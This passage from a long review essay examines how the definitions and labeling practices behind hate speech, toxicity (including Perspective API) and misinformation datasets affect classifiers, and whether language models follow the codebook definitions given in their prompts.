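The models trained on Measuring Hate Speech made the opposite mistake. They did not recognize attacks on men, even though the dataset's definition includes men. Of 528 training texts that mentioned men, 120 were labeled hateful. The researchers found three texts calling men trash, only one of which was labeled hateful. Inconsistent labels seem a more likely cause than a skewed sample, although three examples are very little evidence.

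The main problem with Waseem and Hovy's data may have been a lack of examples. Only 64 training tweets contained the word "black", and only 11 of those were labeled racist. A model could hardly have learned the definition from so few cases, however carefully the raters had applied it.

### Similar definitions did not improve transfer

Khurana and colleagues found that hate speech models did not tend to do better on datasets whose definitions were similar to the one behind their training data, as they should if definitions strongly shape models. The study trained each model on one of six datasets and measured how much of the hate speech in the other five it could find. Khurana and colleagues had expected the model trained on Dynamically Generated Hate Speech to do well on Waseem and Hovy's data, for example, because both definitions exclude dominant groups and cover similar kinds of attack.

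The model trained on Dynamically Generated Hate Speech did best on all the other datasets. It found 90% of the hate speech in Davidson's data and 95% in HateXplain, even though HateXplain's definition includes dominant groups. But the test measured only the share of hateful texts a model caught, so a model could get a perfect score by flagging everything. More than half of this model's training texts were hateful, which may have made it more likely to flag texts. Making hateful texts rarer in its training data significantly lowered its performance on the other datasets.

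Definitions may still matter despite this result. With only six datasets, differences in the texts and in the balance of labels could easily hide the effect of a shared definition.

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) argues that hate speech classifiers transfer poorly to other datasets because they overfit the definition and labeling habits of the one they were trained on. Its alternative breaks hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text targets a protected group. A language model answers the questions, and a decision tree trained on a dataset's labels combines the answers into a verdict. This system was usually less accurate than a conventional classifier when trained and tested on the same dataset, but it lost less accuracy when tested on others.

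The decision tree could also help auditors, because it shows which answers predict a dataset's labels. If a definition requires hate speech to target a protected group, but the answer about the target does little to predict the labels, the raters may have ignored that requirement. But the language model's mistakes could also produce this pattern, so an auditor would still need to read some of the texts.

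### What Perspective API measures

Perspective API has had far more influence than any of these experimental classifiers. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak, it processed 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Read literally, this definition requires both conditions, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the labeling scheme let raters call a comment toxic if it met either one. A crude joke between friends that is unlikely to make anyone leave would be toxic under the labeling scheme but not under the public definition.

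It is unclear how many of Jigsaw's labels this affects. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes a rating template that used the public definition, with both conditions. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters of an earlier set of 1.8 million comments chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

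Even with the right wording, raters would have to predict how other people will react. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same comment can drive one reader away and keep another scrolling, so a rater has to decide whose reaction counts without guidance from the definition.

The choice of raters may therefore matter. Goyal and colleagues had three groups of Americans rate 25,500 comments with the same template. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. On a four-point scale, the African American group's average rating differed from that of the third group by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ group's did for 12.5%. The differences went in both directions and largely canceled out in the overall ratings. Some were probably noise,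 since each group gave only five ratings per comment. But 71% of the comments with these differences mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the groups' averages matched exactly.

### Perspective as a filter and a grader

Developers have also used Perspective's scores to build and test language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate models. To filter training data, a developer scores each text with Perspective and discards those above a chosen threshold. The language model isn't trained on the discarded texts, so a decision about how to rate rude comments can affect a chatbot not built for moderation.

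Perspective's mistakes don't affect all groups equally. Besides the dialect problem that Sap and colleagues documented, it has given high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A filter based on these scores would remove many such sentences, and a model trained on the remaining text would see fewer examples of how gay people write about themselves.

If the developer then grades the model with Perspective too, this loss may raise its safety score, because a model that rarely mentions gay people will produce fewer sentences that Perspective wrongly labels toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circularity confirms errors instead of exposing them. Their argument is persuasive, but they don't measure how much of any particular model's behavior comes from filtering.

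The scores could also change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers used a newer version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic openings by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. Jigsaw's published definition was the same in 2022 as in 2018, so the scores probably changed because Jigsaw had retrained its model.

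Researchers will be unable to repeat such comparisons after December 31, 2026, when Perspective shuts down, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help users switch to an alternative. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it.

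Its definition will partly outlive it. Detoxify, a popular open-source alternative, learned from Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### Benchmarks for stereotypes

Tests for social bias can also have unclear definitions. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines four benchmarks meant to measure stereotyping. Each uses pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as the social group they mention. Some benchmarks calculate a bias score from which sentence a language model assigns a higher probability, and others from which person a program matches to a pronoun.

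Blodgett and colleagues found that these benchmarks often do not explain clearly what they measure. If a benchmark gives equal weight to a pair about a nationality being violent and a pair about its favorite food, it treats a harmless association as seriously as a demeaning one. Developers who train a model to score better on such a benchmark would adopt its unwritten definition of stereotyping.

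### Why audits cannot isolate the definition

Davidson's dataset and HateXplain differ in their texts and raters as well as their definitions. Adding a few more datasets to the comparison doesn't help much, because each has its own combination of the three.

Rater error can make labels inconsistent even within one dataset. Khurana et al. (2022) note that Founta's data include retweets with identical text but different labels. A definition could justify this only if it took account of who posted the tweet. If a model trained on these data is inconsistent, an auditor can't assume that the definition was vague.

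The effect of sampling is easiest to see in Perspective's problem with identity terms. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels for accuracy, but users still found that the model wrongly flagged comments containing such terms. A second audit found that most training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. The model had learned to associate the words with toxicity, much as the hate speech model may have done with "white".

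Jigsaw responded by adding non-toxic comments that contained some of these terms. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of the model with the sixth, using simple artificial sentences. They measured how often a harmless sentence containing a given term scored lower than a toxic sentence without that term. This rose from 43%, which is worse than guessing, to 91% for "homosexual", and from 57% to 84% for "gay".

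The added comments are the most likely cause, although other changes between the two versions could have contributed. In a separate test on short, real comments, the groups whose results did not improve, such as black and Asian people, were ones for which Jigsaw had added no non-toxic examples. A new sample can apparently change a model's behavior a great deal without any change to the definition.

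## Comparisons of rival ways to label misinformation

Several organizations have rated the same news sites and checked the same political claims, so misinformation researchers can keep the material fixed and see how much a result depends on whose labels they use. This avoids part of the problem with audits of hate speech datasets.

### What experts mean by misinformation

Whoever writes a misinformation rubric has to decide whether the label covers only false claims or also misleading ones, and whether it matters if the person spreading a claim believes it. They also have to decide whether raters judge single claims or whole publishers, and who has the final say on what is true. Under Facebook's rules on COVID-19, health authorities largely had that say.

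Some researchers make harm part of the definition too. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) requires a false or misleading claim that "may cause public harm", and has a separate "borderline" label for posts that contribute to a misleading narrative without outright falsehoods. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (2025) requires that the statement has already had negative consequences. A dangerous rumor about a vaccine that nobody has acted on yet would meet the first definition but not the second. Raters could hardly apply the second definition from the text alone, since the text doesn't show what its readers did afterward.

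Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023), in *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, asked 150 academic experts to choose the best definition of misinformation. The table shows the results for all the experts and for those who use qualitative or quantitative methods.

| Definition | All | Qualitative | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and misleading information | 43% | 33% | 50% |
| False and misleading information spread unintentionally | 30% | 41% | 25% |
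| False information | 11% | 0% | 15% |
| Misleading information | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| False information spread unintentionally | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Misleading information spread unintentionally | 5% | 10% | 1% |

Altay and colleagues interpret the popular phrase "false and misleading" as including misleading information that isn't false, though some experts may have read it as requiring both. The experts were more divided over intent. About 40% of them chose a definition limited to unintentional spreading. The share was 57% among qualitative researchers and 30% among quantitative researchers.

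The experts didn't always follow their own definitions. Three quarters agreed that lies are a form of misinformation. Since 40% had limited the term to unintentional spreading, at least 15% gave both answers. They may have been thinking of people who pass on a lie in good faith, or they may use the word more loosely than they define it.

Most experts counted pseudoscience (85%) and conspiracy theories (79%) as misinformation, and 77% excluded satire. Other cases divided them by discipline. Among psychologists, 64% counted hyperpartisan headlines as misinformation, compared with 23% of political scientists. For clickbait headlines, the figures were 65% of computational scientists and 22% of political scientists. A detector could therefore flag quite different headlines depending on which discipline's experts wrote its rubric. Altay and colleagues caution that the disciplines may also understand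 "hyperpartisan" differently. R Street, an American free-market think tank, calls in *It's Time to Define Misinformation and Disinformation* for surveys that include more right-of-center scholars, whose answers might also differ.

### Five lists of fake news sites

Researchers who study fake news on social media often count links to sites on a list of fake news sites rather than judge individual stories. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) tested how much the choice of list matters, using about a million tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump posted between December 2015 and the end of 2016.

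Bozarth and colleagues compared five lists of fake news sites. Scholars and librarians had compiled one, and three came from PolitiFact, the Daily Dot and Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. The fifth merged several earlier lists. Nearly half of the sites were on only one list, and 5.7% were on all five. The researchers paired each list with each of three lists of mainstream sites, then calculated the share of fake news among tweets that linked to a site on either list.

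| Question | Answer across the lists |
|---|---|
| How much of the shared news was fake? | From under 3% to over 40% |
| How much, leaving out sites of mixed accuracy? | From 1.3% to 20.1% |
| Did the share rise during the general election campaign? | Yes, with every pair of lists |
| Did the share rise after a scandal? | Yes with some pairs, no with others |
| Which topics did fake news sites favor? | Much the same topics with every pair |

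Sites of mixed accuracy have a large effect because people shared them, on average, four to five times as often as the average listed site. Leaving them out cut the highest estimate roughly in half. Removing these sites tests a definition better than comparing two lists does, because the tweets and the rest of each list stay the same. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from coverage, since the Daily Dot listed 175 sites and Media Bias/Fact Check listed 1,183.

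The choice of list affected the measured amount of fake news more than its pattern. Fake news sites devoted about 10% of their articles to Clinton's emails, twice the share on mainstream sites, and this difference held for every pair of lists. Trends matched more closely across lists during the general election campaign than before or after it. Bozarth and colleagues suggest this is because fact-checkers had concentrated on publishers active in those months. With the same mainstream sites for comparison, the share of fake news rose after a scandal under the scholars' list but fell under PolitiFact's.

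### Similar rankings of news sources, different cutoffs

Two lists can share few sites even if their authors would agree about every site on them. The Daily Dot and Media Bias/Fact Check lists had the lowest overlap score, 0.08, which is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. That score means that about 100 of the Daily Dot's 175 sites were also on the longer Media Bias/Fact Check list. If all 175 had been on it, the score would still have been only 0.15.

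In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared scores for sites that more than one organization had rated. Across six sets of ratings, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, although the organizations used different criteria. An expert interviewed for *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) warned that there is "no objective map" for classifying news sources. The similar rankings count against a strong version of that view, unless all the organizations share the same biases. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method couldn't remove shared biases.

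A high correlation means two organizations rank sites in a similar order, but they can still set different cutoffs for unreliable news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, fails sites that score below 60 out of 100. The table shows four sites' scores, which Lin and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
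| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Applying NewsGuard's cutoff to all four columns would make the Chicago Tribune unreliable only in the fact-checkers' column and Fox News reliable only in Ad Fontes Media's. The scales aren't really comparable, so a researcher who switches from one to another should also reconsider the cutoff.

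A low NewsGuard score also doesn't necessarily mean that a site publishes falsehoods. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes nine NewsGuard criteria, which include correcting errors and separating news from opinion, so a site that mixes opinion into accurate reporting loses points.

### Fact-checkers and half-truths

Fact-checkers rarely check the same claim. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, searched 11,639 articles from Snopes and found that only 749 matched a claim in PolitiFact's articles from the same years. The two organizations gave 521 of these claims (69.6%) the same rating. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228. In 98 cases, Snopes had used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as "miscaptioned". In 57, the claims differed in an important detail, and in 13, Snopes had called a claim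 unproven that PolitiFact rated false. Another 59 differed in focus, and one was a real contradiction.

Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree almost completely, but they don't count the 59 differences in focus as disagreements. One of these differences concerned a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Both fact-checkers knew that salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim false, but PolitiFact rated it mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. They disagreed about whether a related truth should soften the verdict, a question that a rubric should answer. A model trained on both verdicts would receive two labels for nearly the same sentence.

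*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) cites two other comparisons that found similar rates of agreement. In one, two American fact-checkers reached the same verdict on 49 of 77 shared claims, and in the other, Brazilian fact-checkers agreed on 97 of 142.

Fact-checkers disagree mostly about claims that are partly true. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) took 513 statements by President Trump that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse and looked for them in The Washington Post's database of his false or misleading claims. For statements that both had graded for deceptiveness, the grades had a correlation of 0.451. The two nearly always agreed on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods, but the Post's grades for half-true statements looked almost random. For example, the Post gave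 its worst grade to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement on whether a statement was false at all. The Post's database is only a partial test of this because it omits statements the Post considered true, so a statement that PolitiFact rated false and the Post thought accurate would look like one the Post had never checked. Some better evidence comes from the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one of which appeared in the database, and from a random sample of 100 PolitiFact verdicts. Snopes had checked eight of the statements in that sample and FactCheck.org had checked 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether they were true.

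Ratings of sources probably agree better than ratings of individual claims for several reasons. A source rating averages over many articles, so a few hard cases matter little. The rated sites also range from Reuters to Infowars, while fact-checkers mostly pick claims that are already in doubt. The figures also measure different things, since a correlation can stay high when one organization is consistently stricter than another, but the number of identical verdicts falls. When Markowitz and colleagues calculated a correlation for claims, the result fell within the range that Lin and colleagues found for sources.

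Experts can disagree about a claim even when they have the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same five claims using shared research abstracts, and their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of changes to the task. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two careful experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they support "most".

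### Experts or politically balanced panels

Professional fact-checkers investigate claims before they rate them. Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers' work "merits confidence", but Fernández-Roldan and Teira (2024) argue in *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking* that political fact-checkers don't deliver reproducible verdicts. Each side can cite part of the evidence, which suggests that agreement is high for outright falsehoods and poor for half-truths.

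Some critics also accuse fact-checkers of liberal bias. Altuncu and colleagues ran reports from 39 fact-checking organizations through a language model that estimates political lean. More organizations leaned left than right, although a fair number leaned right. This is weak evidence of bias in the verdicts, because fact-checking reports quote the claims they examine, and the model's estimates could reflect the wording of those claims.

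Politically balanced groups of ordinary people are the main alternative. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk rated articles from only the headline and opening sentences. The average rating of a small, balanced group correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

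This result strongly supports using lay raters, who are cheaper and much easier to recruit. But because Allen and colleagues used the fact-checkers as the standard, they could show only that a balanced group is a good substitute for them, not that it is more accurate. The result is also some evidence that politics did not strongly influence the fact-checkers' ratings, since a balanced group should otherwise have ranked the articles differently.

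The averaging is essential because individual lay raters are unreliable. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had crowdworkers judge political statements on several truth scales and found low agreement within each scale. The ranking of statements also changed with the scale, with rank correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Some of that change may be noise, since raters who disagree with each other on one scale are unlikely to produce matching rankings on two.

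Lay raters who see only a headline would probably miss a false story if its headline is sober. They could also be easier to manipulate. Nobody has yet shown that crowd ratings of news sites can withstand manipulation, according to an account of research on news quality in Nieman Lab, a journalism website at Harvard. A project could reasonably use balanced groups of lay raters to screen large numbers of articles and send technical or disputed ones to experts. It would still need a rule for half-truths, because experts don't agree on those either.

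### How a classifier learns the publisher instead of the truth

Checking every article is slow, so many datasets give each article the label of its publisher. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Daily Mail article about the politician Roy Moore suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The article was reliable and similar to coverage on highly rated sites, but its label was "unreliable" because the Daily Mail has a low rating.

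A classifier trained on such labels can do well by recognizing publishers. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues trained models on NELA, a large news dataset. They first split the articles at random, so the same publishers appeared in the training and test data. They then trained models without some publishers and tested them only on articles from those publishers. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

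| Model and input | Familiar publishers | New publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based model, headline only | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, headline only | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9% | 80.4% |

RoBERTa's accuracy on full articles fell from 97% to about 80% when it was tested on publishers held out of training. The size of the drop is uncertain because accuracy varied by about 12 percentage points depending on which publishers were held out. The 80% accuracy also doesn't prove that the model detects falsehoods, because unreliable sites may share habits, such as emotive headlines, that help a model recognize a new one.

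In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined another popular dataset, in which all the genuine articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appears in 99% of the genuine articles. Removing it, along with duplicate articles and topic labels, lowered a simple classifier's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words that the classifier relied on most, and it still scored 0.93. The two groups of articles differ in style throughout, so deleting a few telltale words would not fix the dataset.

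Verma also tested classifiers trained on this dataset on LIAR, a collection of short claims with PolitiFact's verdicts. They ranked a false claim above a true one only 54% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. A classifier that had learned something general about falsity should have done better, even though the change from long articles to single claims would also have hurt performance. Using a more capable model, DistilBERT, did not help. It scored higher than the simpler classifier on familiar topics but lost more than twice as much precision on new ones.

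Defining falsity more carefully would probably change a classifier trained this way very little, since an article's text rarely shows whether it is true. Moving a popular publisher from the reliable to the unreliable list could have a much larger effect, because the classifier might start flagging everything written in a similar style.

### Language models as raters of misinformation

Language models can use a written definition and may have been trained on information about a claim, so they don't have to rely on style alone. But "misinformation" in their rubrics can mean something other than false claims. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation tool that grades texts by risk, puts educational descriptions of conspiracy theories at the lowest level and detailed instructions for spreading false information two levels higher. A guide to running a rumor campaign would therefore get a high risk grade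 even if every sentence in it were true.

Other projects ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (2025) had language models rate credibility from 1 to 5 and varied the instructions. One version asked about the intention behind the text, which is different from credibility because people often share false stories sincerely. The variations were meant to test how sensitive the models were to wording, so they don't compare full definitions.

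Two language models can be equally accurate and still label different numbers of items as misinformation. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) used three models, called Nano, Mini and Gemini, to find misinformation about breast cancer in TikTok search results. The published scores imply the following counts for a sample of 50 items that people had also labeled.

| Rater | Labeled as misinformation | Matched the human label |
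|---|---|---|
| Human | 19 | – |
| Nano | 19 | 44 |
| Mini | 13 | 44 |
| Gemini | 13 | 42 |

Nano and Mini each matched the human label on 44 items, but Nano's labels would give a misinformation rate of 38% and Mini's would give 26%. On a larger sample of 386 items, Nano agreed with each of the other two models 92% of the time.

Models may also recognize claims that fact-checkers have already debunked. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three models rated the credibility of news and misinformation from 1 to 7. All three rated credible news well above false claims from fact-checkers' archives. For newly generated misinformation, the gap shrank to 0.38 points for one model and 0.61 for another. *Beyond Belief* notes that the models may have seen the archived claims or their rebuttals in training. If so, they would be repeating the fact-checkers' verdicts, and a new definition in the prompt might have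 little effect on their ratings. The gap may also have shrunk because the generated texts were more convincing.

The labels that researchers use to grade models can be wrong too. In *NewsBench*, AI judges agreed only moderately with experts about which claims were true. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One report, for instance, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. The experts had apparently accepted the claim as roughly right, while the judge applied a stricter standard.

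No study seems to trace the effect of a definition of misinformation through to a model's output. Bozarth and colleagues changed the list of fake news sites but didn't train a classifier on each version, and Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers but didn't compare rival definitions. Researchers have looked for a political lean in models trained on truthfulness data, but that is a different question. Sites of mixed accuracy would be a good place to start, because labeling them fake would mean training a classifier on a lot of ordinary news labeled as fake.

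## Tests of whether language models apply the definition they are given

Researchers can rewrite one clause of the rubric in a language model's prompt, run the model on the same texts again and compare the labels, without recruiting raters or retraining the model. But a correct label can't show whether the model used the definition or its existing idea of the category, so researchers often create cases in which the two would lead to different labels.

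### Familiar labels with unfamiliar definitions

Suppose a codebook gives the label "assassination" the definition of a riot, and a model has to label a report of two crowds fighting. A model that answers "assassination" has followed the definition in its prompt, while one that answers "riot" has relied on the word's usual meaning. No real rubric would define assassination this way, so the test is purely diagnostic.

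Halterman and Keith ran this test with their codebook on political violence in Pakistan and two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. Both models did worse than with the normal codebook. They also did worse when neutral names such as "LABEL_1" replaced the real ones, a change that removes the familiar word's help without adding a conflict. Both could match a definition to its label when the researchers quoted it word for word, so they could at least find the relevant text.

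Another of their tests adds an arbitrary exception to a category, under which the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. The researchers also add a sentence about elephants to some documents. The model should reject the category only if the codebook contains the exception and the document contains the elephant sentence. To pass, it has to answer correctly in all four combinations of codebook and document, so a model that merely reacts to the odd sentence fails. Both models did poorly. The same weakness appears in a real example from party manifestos, where Mistral-7B put a statement in favor of education funding under welfare, although the codebook's entry for welfare excludes education.

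*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* measured how often a model follows each source named in the title. The study moved every definition to a different label, in ten arrangements, and had Mistral-7B label 1,000 texts from each of three collections.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the usual label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
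| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Even a model applying the new definitions would misjudge some texts. Under the normal codebook, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of about 0.64 on the protest reports, 0.55 on the violence reports and 0.42 on the manifestos. But it followed the reassigned definitions far less often than would be expected from those scores. On the protest reports, its labels matched the new definitions slightly less often than the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight labels at random.

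The definitions did affect the model's labels, though. If it had ignored them, it should have kept the usual label for roughly half of the violence reports, but it did so for only 21%. The conflicting text seems to have disrupted the model's labeling more than it guided it. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the new definition for 24.5% of the protest and violence reports in a smaller test, but for none of 200 manifesto sentences. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

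In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested models on texts from HateXplain, pairing the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal" with their three definitions in all six possible ways. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.42 with the correct pairing and averaged 0.27 across the five wrong ones. Mistral-7B scored 0.05 in both cases.

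Mohammadi and colleagues conclude in one place that models often fall back on what they already know, and in another that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. A single score can't show which conclusion is right, because it doesn't distinguish a model that followed the wrong source from one that was simply confused. They deliberately left out disputed definitions and tested only ones that were clearly right or wrong. Someone writing a hate speech rubric has to choose among reasonable definitions, which a model might accept more easily than a plain contradiction.

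### Old examples can preserve an old definition

Prompts often contain labeled examples as well as definitions. In another part of *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, the prompt included labeled examples similar to the text the model had to label. When every definition had a new label but the examples kept their old ones, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new scheme was about 0.02. Relabeling the same examples to match the new scheme, with the definitions unchanged, raised F1 to between 0.49 and 0.70.

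The model may largely have copied the labels of similar texts. On the violence reports and manifestos, a simple program that gave each text the most common label among its examples, without using any definition, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples produced under the normal codebook. Lu and colleagues' moderation system deliberately uses this effect by taking a vote among similar labeled posts. But if a team revises a definition and leaves the old examples in the prompt, the model may still apply the old policy.

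Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82 by training it on human-labeled reports with the codebook in the prompt. In the later study, such training made two models keep the usual labels more often under every rearrangement, by an average of up to 29 percentage points. Much of the accuracy gain therefore probably comes from learning how earlier coders labeled such texts, which is useful as long as the definition stays the same.

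### More guidance helps, but so does its position

Detailed definitions may still be useful. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small language models classify what one political actor does to another. Their codebook draws fine distinctions. For example, the correct label for an activist's hunger strike is "threaten" when the activist announces it, "protest" when the activist carries it out, and "yield" when the activist ends it after negotiations.

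The researchers compared three levels of guidance. With only the names of the 15 categories, the models had an average macro-F1 of 0.457. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, weighting them equally however common they are.) Short definitions raised it to 0.574. Adding examples, notes on boundaries and rules for commonly confused categories raised it to 0.633. When the models only had to distinguish cooperation from conflict, the same guidance raised the score from 0.893 to just 0.914. A detailed rubric seems to help most when a category's name alone doesn't make clear what belongs in it.

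He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the most detailed codebook. This changed 21.2% of the predictions on 312 examples, although the labels and definitions stayed the same. Accuracy hardly moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the new order fixed about as many errors as it introduced, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. With the shorter definitions, reversing the order changed 25.5% of predictions, so more guidance made the models only slightly more stable.

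He and colleagues also swapped labels, and F1 against the new scheme fell to between 0.06 and 0.19. This result is harder to interpret because the prompts still used some of the original label names in the instructions and definitions. The models may have failed because the instructions were contradictory, rather than because they kept applying the familiar meanings.

### Revising a single clause

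Rubric authors usually revise a category by clarifying or narrowing it. Tai and Li tested such revisions with Llama-3.3-70B. They first read texts that the model and the human coders had labeled differently and looked in the codebook for the cause of the disagreement.

In the codebook on political violence, the definition of an assassination requires that somebody deliberately targeted the victim. But a clarification, which doesn't mention targeting, adds that the label applies when a body is found with bullet wounds. The model followed this clarification and labeled unexplained killings as assassinations. The codebook also described the category "other" mostly by what didn't belong elsewhere, which gave the model little basis for choosing it.

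Tai and Li rewrote both entries. A body with signs of violence now counts as an assassination only if the report indicates that somebody singled out the victim. On 1,045 reports not used in the revision, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 for riots, whose entry had not changed, also rose from 0.73 to 0.77, probably because the model put fewer riots under "other".

Tai and Li's second codebook, on how politicians describe European summits, contained a contradiction. One rule treated statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as purely descriptive, while another allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. After they resolved this, F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.65 for statements that share credit and fell slightly for descriptive statements.

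Llama-3.3-70B evidently could respond to one clause in a long codebook, even though it rarely followed definitions that contradicted their labels. This is probably because these revisions were compatible with the labels' ordinary meanings. If so, a model may accept a clause that excludes insults to men from hate speech more readily than it would accept calling a riot an assassination. This remains a guess until someone tests it on the same model.

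A clause that helps one model can hurt another. Tai and Li wrote another revision to fix an error made by a different model, Gemma-4-31B. For statements that share credit, it raised Gemma's F1 by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. An organization that switches models may therefore have to test its rubric again. Tai and Li also caution that a higher F1 shows only closer agreement with the existing human labels, not that the new definition is better.

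### Rival definitions of toxicity

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested something closer to the choice a rubric author faces. They gave nine language models definitions of toxicity, offensive language and hate speech from several datasets. Some definitions covered only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, while others covered any disruptive behavior in an online game. Each model labeled 1,000 texts per dataset, sometimes with that dataset's definition and sometimes with one from elsewhere.

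Narrow definitions made the models label 7 to 12 percentage points fewer texts as toxic than the human annotators did, and broad ones made them label 9 to 13 points more. The gap between the narrowest and broadest result was about 25 points. Casanova and colleagues call these definitions misaligned because they weren't the datasets' own, but a model that flags fewer texts under a narrower definition is following its prompt.

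The shift still doesn't prove that the models applied each clause. A definition that mentions race, religion and gender might make a model generally more cautious about flagging text, and the share of flagged texts would fall similarly. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the labels changed on the texts that the two definitions treat differently, such as general abuse that mentions no group.

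Other results suggest that what the models had already learned strongly influenced their answers. Adding a dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Definitions and examples together corrected 34.8% of the errors that the models made without a definition. The correction rate was lowest, at 20.8%, for errors that a model had made with more than 90% confidence.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to a dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were more similar tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets. This is not evidence that the similarity caused the accuracy, but it suggests that comparing explanations with a definition could help someone choose a model without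 labeled data.

The 34.8% figure is an imperfect measure of how often models follow definitions. Casanova and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the human label, but Khurana and colleagues found that human labels often depart from the written definition. A model that stuck to such an "error" might have been applying the definition correctly. A definition of hate speech written for comments on Fox News articles gave slightly higher average accuracy (82.6%) than the datasets' own definitions did, so the definition that best predicts a dataset's labels isn't always the one its raters used.

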